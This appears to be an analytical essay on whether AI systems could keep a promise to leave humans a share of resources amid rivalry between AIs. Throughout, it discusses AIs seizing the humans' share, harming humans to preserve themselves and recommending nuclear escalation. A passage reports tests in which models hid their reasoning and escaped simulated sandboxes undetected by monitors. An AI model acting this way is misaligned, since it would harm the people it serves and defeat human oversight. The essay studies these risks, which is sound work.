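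Some versions of the questions added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. This is close to telling an AI that it faces an emergency. The added sentences increased the rate of nuclear threats and strikes by at most 8.3 percentage points, and had no significant effect on five of the eight models. Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. The average rate was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

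Together with Payne's results, this suggests that mentioning danger to a model affects it less than having it play through a crisis it is about to lose. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models and only Payne's rewarded escalation. But the results are a reason to be cautious about safety tests that describe an emergency in one paragraph and ask what the AI would do.

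The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, reordering the options each time, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If an AI's judgement about an emergency varied this much, humans could not predict when it would take their share, even if they knew its goals and the rule it was trying to follow.

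A smaller result is more hopeful. The arms-control questions normally offered a choice between cooperating and refusing. When the researchers let models reject both options, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. An emergency exception would require this kind of conditional answer, which the catering agents rarely gave.

### An experiment closer to the fair-share promise

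No agent in the games and crises described above has to decide whether to take a weaker party's promised share to defend itself against a rival, which is an important part of the problem. The diners and caterers have no enemies, and Payne's nuclear powers are not responsible for anyone else's share.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) is more relevant because it examines whether agents harm humans to preserve themselves. It covers 11 models and 570 simulations of 13 rounds each. To test the fair-share promise, an experiment would also need an agent that had made a promise earlier and a rival that becomes more dangerous if the agent keeps the promise.

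Researchers could build such a test from the contest function. One agent would control resources of 1 and promise, in its own words, a tenth to a much weaker agent before it knew whether it would have a rival. An equally strong rival would then appear. On each turn, the first agent would decide how much of the weaker agent's share to take for defence. War would break out on a random turn, and the contest function would set each side's chance of winning. If the first agent won, the game would continue for several more turns so researchers could see whether it gave anything back.

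The scoring could separate a reasonable response to danger from a weak commitment. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for winning and another w points if it wins without touching the share. As calculated earlier, with k = 5 it does better to leave the share alone whenever w is above 0.35. An agent that takes the share when w is 0.2 is therefore responding reasonably to the scores, but one that takes it when w is 0.5 is putting more weight on its safety than the scores justify. Returning the share after the war would earn no points, so an agent that returned it anyway would show that it cared about the promise itself.

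A control version could include a rival that clearly has no means of attacking. If agents took the share about as often in that version and still said they needed it for defence, defence would be an excuse. The researchers should also vary the instructions, telling some agents to win, telling others to keep their agreements, and giving the rest neither instruction. Under common statistical standards, distinguishing a 50% rate of taking the share from a 60% rate would require nearly 400 games of each version.

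## Agreements and guarantees that could make the promise hold

Keeping a promise to humans makes an AI more vulnerable to a rival that doesn't make the same sacrifice. The most direct remedy is to persuade the rival to do the same. Other arrangements would divide up space before anyone can race for it, let AIs check each other's intentions, or give humans something to bargain with.

### An exemption that both AIs respect

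Suppose that two equal AIs agree to leave the same fraction h of their resources to humans. Each then has 1 − h for defence, and the contest function gives

p = (1 − h)ᵏ / ((1 − h)ᵏ + (1 − h)ᵏ) = 1/2

whatever h and k are. In the opening example, the humans' tenth came entirely from the cooperative AI's half and left it with 40 parts against 50. If the rival pays half of it, each AI has 45 parts and humans still have 10. With k = 5, the cooperative AI's chance of winning rises from 25% to 50%. Growth doesn't upset the balance, because equal economies that set aside equal fractions stay equal even under Forethought's accelerating formula.

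AIs of unequal strength have to decide what counts as an equal sacrifice. With k = 5, an AI with 1.0 wins 75% of the time against a rival with 0.8. Its chance stays the same if each gives up a tenth of what it has, but rises to 78% if each gives up 0.1. Under Hirshleifer's difference formula, equal amounts leave the odds unchanged and equal percentages help the weaker side. The weaker AI should therefore ask for equal percentage cuts, whichever formula is right.

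A selfish rival's reason to sign is less obvious. If the rival expects the cooperative AI to keep its promise even when the rival doesn't sign, it should refuse, because refusing raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%. If it expects the AI to take the human share when threatened, refusing gives it no military advantage, but signing still means giving up resources.

Peace could make up for this. In the bargaining model of war, if a war would destroy 20% of everything, each of two equal AIs can expect 40% from fighting. A settlement that gives each of them 45% and humans 10% is better for both than war. In principle, humans could get up to 20%, the full amount that war would destroy. The rival would rather split that 20% with only the other AI, so the cooperative AI has to make the human share a condition of peace.

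This reasoning works only if the rival values a partial share. A power maximiser that cares only about complete control gets nothing from 45%, so it prefers even a ruinous war it might win. One that values every unit of resources equally would sign, but on these figures it would do better to fight once its chance of winning passed 56%.

### Cheats and newcomers

If the rival signs and then secretly uses the tenth it agreed to leave alone, the cooperative AI is back to a 37% chance of winning with k = 5. It could restore even odds by using its own exempted tenth, but humans would then lose their whole share because of a violation they had no part in.

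The AIs could instead agree to punish a cheat by more than it gained. Suppose cheating gains it 0.1, inspectors catch it with a chance of c, and it then has to give up the gain and pay a penalty F. Cheating doesn't pay if

c × F > (1 − c) × 0.1

With c = 50%, a penalty slightly over 0.1 is enough. With c = 10%, the penalty must be more than 0.9, which is almost everything the AI owns. If c is below about 9%, no penalty is large enough, because an AI can't lose more than it has. Under mutually assured compute destruction, the threatened penalty is close to this maximum, but the victim may be afraid to impose it.

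Newcomers are a smaller problem if the signatories help each other. Suppose a third AI that has made no promise has 1.0 and faces two signatories with 0.9 each. If all three fight one another with k = 5, the newcomer wins 46% of the time and each signatory 27%. If the signatories fight together, they win 95% of the time, compared with 97% if they had also kept the human share. An alliance would protect them far more than taking the human share would, so an agreement to exempt humans should probably also commit the AIs to defend one another.

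### When a majority can shut out the rest

An alliance of many AIs could turn on its own members. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If larger economies grow faster, 51 of these people can form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25. If this continues, the bloc shrinks from 26 people to 14, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, who are too evenly matched for either to outgrow the other.

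An AI that joined such a group without knowing who would be excluded would have a 2% chance of getting half of everything and a 98% chance of getting almost nothing. Its average share would still be the 1% it started with. An AI with logarithmic utility would much rather keep its 1%, so cautious AIs have good reason to forbid the first split.

Humans would probably be among the first excluded, since an idle share adds nothing to anyone's trading bloc. But smaller AIs might defend the humans' share out of self-interest. If they helped take it, they would show the other AIs that whoever contributes least can be excluded, and they could be the ones contributing least after another split or two.

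Forethought doubts that fear of setting a precedent would always hold a group together. Members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to bind themselves never to split again. Forethought finds two other possibilities more convincing: a bloc with a shared ideology that gives it no reason to divide further, or a single country whose government can stop parts of it from breaking away. A large group of copies of one AI could be united in both ways, and could then exclude everyone else without its members fearing one another.

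Punishment works badly against a majority. If k = 5, the excluded 49 would have a 45% chance of winning a war they started at once, but only a 15% chance if they waited until the larger bloc had grown tenfold under Forethought's formula. To get the better odds, they would have to attack when the others had done nothing worse than stop trading with them.

### Dividing space before the race starts

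Agreed limits on what each side may take would remove much of the advantage of speed. In the plan to mine Mercury, a builder with a four-year lead gets 98 or 99% of the planet. If the two sides have agreed to take half each, the follower still gets its half, and the cooperative AI can leave the humans' tenth in the ground without losing it to whoever arrives next. Inspectors could also check such an agreement more easily than most, because they can count launches and solar collectors from a distance.

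The most detailed proposal is the Space Governance Plan, a supplement to *AI 2040* that AI Futures Project classes as speculative analysis. It would give each person a share of the universe, which they could keep or sell, and would forbid slavery and torture everywhere. A reader in AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario puts each person's share at about a ten-billionth of what humanity can reach, which is about a trillion stars by Sandberg's estimate of 10²² reachable stars.

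Governments today are discussing access to space rather than shares of it. On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed that American citizens have a right to develop and settle the solar system under United States law. Dinner (2026) notes in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty guarantees freedom of exploration but prohibits nations from claiming sovereignty over other planets. China's government wants all states to have equitable access to space, according to its statement *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance* (Xinhua, 2026). But even with equal access to Mercury, the fastest miner could take nearly all of it.

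A division also becomes harder to negotiate once one side is far ahead. According to Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The speakers think this could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if a space race never happens. A country that expects such a lead has little reason to accept half of the solar system, unless its rival can offer or threaten something on Earth.

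### A guard on every probe

An agreement between AIs would be very hard to enforce in other galaxies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains that if one colony conquers another, colonies in nearby galaxies may take millions of years to find out and respond. Punishing the aggressor would be difficult and take a lot of resources, so each colony would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others.

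The Space Governance Plan briefly suggests a remedy, which Forethought develops. Every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people and their property and enforce contracts. The nightwatchman would always be stronger than anyone else in the colony. It would stop colonists from seizing other people's resources, wasting resources in a race, or launching a probe without its own nightwatchman. It could also enforce contracts, including a promise to leave humans a tenth of each galaxy.

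This would amount to a ban on behaving like a power maximiser. A ban on having such goals would be much harder to enforce, because in the early stages of a race a patient AI with good values and a power maximiser do almost the same things. To enforce a ban on behaviour, the nightwatchman only needs to notice when a colony is burning a star to launch probes and stop it, whatever the colony's reasons.

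Forethought acknowledges that the plan could lock in bad rules and that the nightwatchmen would have to watch all large-scale industry closely. One bug could affect every colony if the nightwatchmen were identical, but varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one had a flaw. If each of the 700 million galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation had one nightwatchman, and failures were independent, each nightwatchman would need less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing for there to be even a 50% chance that none failed. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. To limit the lock-in, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of each other's reach.

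Two rival AIs would have to design the nightwatchman together, and each would worry that the design contained a hidden loyalty to the other. The plan also can't prevent a war in the solar system before the first probe leaves.

### Who would own the humans' share

A guarantee strong enough to protect the humans' share also protects whoever controls that share. Suppose the United States and China divide space, and AIs enforce the division perfectly. If a dictator controls one part, the agreement could keep that dictator in power forever. Today dictators eventually die, and rebels or foreign armies sometimes overthrow them. Advanced medicine might prevent a ruler's death and AI guards might prevent a rebellion, while the other side would have promised not to interfere.

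*How to make the future better*, an essay on long-term priorities, warns that even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. A cooperative AI that delivered the humans' share to governments could then do exactly what it promised while most people got nothing.

Giving shares directly to individuals, as the Space Governance Plan does, reduces this danger but makes the plan harder to negotiate. A reader of the AI Futures Project discussion objects that *AI 2040* explains why its treaty would be good for China but not why it would be good for China's leaders, who would have to sign it and would lose power relative to their newly rich citizens.

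Others worry that religious and political fanatics could use AI to hold whole communities to one belief permanently, which a rule against torture wouldn't prevent. Supporters of the plan answer that agreements to live and let live have worked better than religious wars, and they suggest a right to leave. This answer is fairly good for individuals, since a fanatic with a ten-billionth of the universe controls nobody else's share, but it is much less convincing for a dictator who has a fifth of the universe and decides who may leave.

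### Promises that a rival can read

All of these agreements would be easier if the AIs could see each other's intentions. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) shows how this might work, using games in which players choose programs instead of moves and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Two AIs could both run a program that leaves the human share alone if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise uses that share for defence.

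If both AIs run the program, both respect the humans' share. An AI that switches to a program that takes the share gains no advantage, because the other AI's program detects the difference and does the same. The AIs don't need a reputation or a long future together, as they would if the punishment came later. Tennenholtz proved that players can sustain any outcome this way, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone.

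That result offers humans only limited reassurance, because they are not players in this game. Two AIs could use the same method to divide the human share between themselves. Readable code makes an agreement reliable, but at least one AI must still insist that it include humans.

Tennenholtz's rule is also fragile, since a single different character makes two programs unequal. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), replaced the comparison with a proof. Each of their programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and two programs can both find such a proof even if their code differs. But today's AI systems consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code, and proving things about superintelligences may be no easier. Each AI would also have to know that the code it was reading actually controlled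 its rival's weapons, and that the rival had no hidden copies elsewhere, such as on an asteroid.

Wei Dai and others have suggested that two AIs could avoid this problem by building a successor together. Both would watch every step of its construction and then hand over their resources to it, leaving no rivals to defend against. The successor's goals would be a compromise between theirs, and the cooperative AI could insist that these include the humans' share.

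A joint successor is much less vulnerable to hidden reserves than a shared exemption. If one AI secretly keeps back 0.2 of its resources and the successor has the other 1.8, the successor wins more than 99.99% of the time with k = 5. The greater danger is a hidden flaw in the successor, which could give one side everything. Even if the construction goes well, humans would depend on a single AI that nobody could replace or resist, so the arrangement would suit them only if they were very sure of that AI's goals.

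### Inspections that keep secrets

Unless they merge, AIs would have to inspect each other to verify an agreement, and inspectors who see enough to do that may also learn how to win a war. Drexler proposes structured transparency, in which inspectors learn the answer to an agreed question and as little else as possible. An AI inspector could examine every computer on a site, report only whether the site was complying, and then erase its memory. Forethought mentions the same idea as a way to keep nightwatchmen from abusing what they see.

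Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and it could only examine places it knew about. A reader of the AI Futures Project discussion notes that *AI 2040* aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of computing power. Under Forethought's growth formula, even a hidden advantage of 0.1% would give an AI twice the resources of an otherwise equal rival by the time it had grown about a thousandfold. AI Futures Project is less worried about small secret projects. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has around 500,000 advanced chips in a world with some 200 million, and progresses very slowly because research depends heavily on computing power. That is more reassuring about the years before superintelligence than the years after, when a better idea might matter more than a million extra chips.

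Current evidence suggests that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers often use one AI to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested models before their release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

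*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives details of the tests. Without writing down any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

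The tested version of Claude had its safeguards switched off, but it still refused to try in 64% of runs, so only about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

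Imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating. If inspectors caught a rival's theft 55% of the time, a penalty of 0.09 would be enough to deter it from stealing 0.1. Penalties stop working only when cheats escape detection more than about 91% of the time. But deterrence works only if the victim can still impose the penalty after it discovers the cheating. It may be unable to if growth is accelerating or the cheat has built a decisive weapon.

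Superintelligent inspectors would be far better than today's monitors, but the AIs they inspected would also be far better at hiding things, and nobody knows which side would gain more. Agreements about large physical objects, such as mines and solar collectors, are safer to rely on than agreements about what an AI is thinking, because a project like mining Mercury would be visible even if a superintelligence left it out of its written reasoning.

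### Legal rights for AIs

Humans might also make the promise more reliable by what they offer AIs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein argue that humans should give advanced AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. If an AI has no rights, humans may switch it off or take whatever it has, so it may do better to strike first, even though both sides would prefer peace. If it can own things and trade, it has something to lose from a war, and the value of future trade gives it a reason to keep each bargain.

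Respecting a cooperative AI's property addresses the danger that human distrust leads to conflict. An AI that expects this respect has less reason to hide copies of itself, so humans have less reason to panic about hidden copies. Courts could also settle disputes between AIs, as long as they still had power over the AIs.

A paper from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, takes the opposite approach. It calls for "neutralization" of AIs, which would remove any grounds for claiming that they deserve rights. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, objects that this would damage alignment and make the relationship between humans and AIs adversarial. He argues that developers who don't want AIs that deserve rights should consider not building them.

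Property rights would protect what humans own, but not their share of the total. Suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth and it grows by 5% a year, while the AIs' 10% grows by 50%. After ten years humans have 20% of the total, although nobody has stolen anything from them. They are much richer than before, but their smaller share leaves them much less able to enforce the law. A fair-share promise would also have to give humans a claim on the growth, such as a tax or shares in the AIs' industries.

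Once AIs no longer need human labour, humans keep their rights only if the AIs want to keep the legal system. They might, because it also protects them from one another. If humans and AIs own property under the same laws, an AI that helps confiscate the humans' share weakens its own title. Similarly, a small AI would endanger itself by helping a majority exclude the weakest. But powerful AIs could write a law that covers only AIs. Human societies excluded slaves and foreigners from legal protection for centuries while keeping property rights among their own members.

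### Caps and shared institutions

Goldstein recommends four other ways to reduce the risk of war between humans and AIs. Better measurement of AI capabilities would help both sides agree on who would win. Caps on their growth would prevent sudden power shifts. AIs designed to resemble humans would more easily settle on the same obvious limits as humans. A role in democratic institutions would let AIs pursue their interests without fighting.

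A cap doesn't depend on human labour, but someone has to enforce it. Humans could do so while they still controlled chip factories and power stations. After that, the AIs would have to enforce it on one another, which would require the same inspections as a shared exemption. A cap would be useful mainly for prolonging the period in which humans are strong enough to negotiate.

Voters who can copy themselves are a problem for democratic institutions, because a million AI voters that doubled in number every month would outnumber eight billion people after thirteen months. Humans would therefore need fixed representation or a veto over decisions about their own share. A veto would be worth little without some way to enforce it, though it could still help by making a violation obvious to other AIs. Such institutions would probably last longest if the AIs also used them to settle disputes among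 themselves, since the AIs would then have a reason to protect them.

### What humans can refuse to make

Thompson argues that humans have leverage even over a superintelligence that cares nothing for them, because it can't steal what they have not yet made. The argument adds two cases to the "market for theft" between competing AIs.

In one, humans can't leave, but a patient AI still restrains itself to protect its future income. Thompson uses zinc as the example. The AI can steal everything now and get S, after which people have no reason to make much zinc and it gets only s in each later period. Or it can take a moderate tax T in every period. It prefers the tax if

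δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is how much it values the next period compared with this one. With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, δ has to be at least 0.67. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they don't grow old, and adds that an AI might cap its own takings so that humans will produce more.

A dangerous rival can undo this patience, because an AI that may not survive the year has less reason to protect next year's income. Suppose δ is 0.95 in peacetime. If a rival has a chance x of destroying the AI in each period, δ is effectively 0.95 × (1 − x), which falls below 0.67 once x exceeds about 30%. Thompson's AI would then steal everything, even if it were immortal in peacetime. The stolen zinc might also help it win the war.

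In the other case, the AI has only one chance to deal with humans. It will steal any surplus they produce, so they threaten to make only what they need for themselves. The AI must then pay in advance for anything more. Thompson shows that it will do this if β ≥ I/E, where β is its patience, E is what it gains from the trade, and I is what it gains by ignoring humans and doing something else. If I = 2 and E = 3, β has to be at least 0.67. But if better machines reduce E to 1.5, β would have to be at least 1.33, and it can't be more than 1. The AI then ignores humans, and they live at subsistence level.

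Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence might keep buying from humans. Even if it can produce zinc better than they do, its computing power may have more valuable uses. The argument is sound as long as humans need few resources that the AI wants. If the land and energy that feed a miner could run several mining robots instead, the AI gains more by taking those resources than by trading with the miner.

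Humans can't protect the matter and sunlight in their share by withholding production or moving to a competitor, because nobody has to produce matter or sunlight. Withholding production gives humans real leverage while AIs depend on human engineers, miners and power-plant workers, but almost none afterwards.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | What breaks it | Does it survive once AIs don't need human labour? |
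|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption shared by rivals | Keeping the promise weakens one AI | Hidden cheating, power maximisers | Yes, if AIs can inspect one another |
| Alliance that punishes cheats | Cheating and newcomers | A majority that turns on the rest | Yes |
| Division of space | A race for unowned resources | One side's large lead, rulers who keep the share | Yes, if AIs enforce it |
| Nightwatchmen on probes | Violations too far away to punish | A hidden flaw or bad rules | Yes |
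| Readable code | Doubt about a rival's intentions | Hidden copies, code nobody can interpret | Yes |
| Joint successor | The rivalry itself | Wrong goals, with no one left to correct them | Yes |
| Structured transparency | Inspections that reveal secrets | Sites the inspectors don't know about | Yes |
| Legal rights for AIs | Fear of attack between humans and AIs | Laws that exclude humans | Only if AIs value the same laws |
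| Capability caps | Sudden power shifts | An AI outside the cap | Only if AIs enforce them |
| Shared institutions | Disputes with no peaceful outlet | AIs that outvote or ignore humans | Only if AIs need them too |
| Withheld production | Theft of what humans make | Machines that replace human work | No |

Arrangements that AIs would enforce are the most likely to last, but humans have the most influence over the terms while AIs still need human labour. The terms of treaties between the United States and Native American nations grew harsher as American power increased, which suggests that the weaker side should negotiate early. For example, humans could refuse to build more chip factories until rival AIs had accepted a shared exemption and let inspectors in.

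The AIs that sign an early agreement won't be the ones that have to keep it, because they will have helped to design more capable successors by then. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a successor will keep its predecessor's promises. The rivalry that threatens the AI's promise could also weaken humans while they are still trying to secure it. Workers may be most reluctant to strike for better terms just when it matters, since their country could fall behind one whose workers stay on the job.
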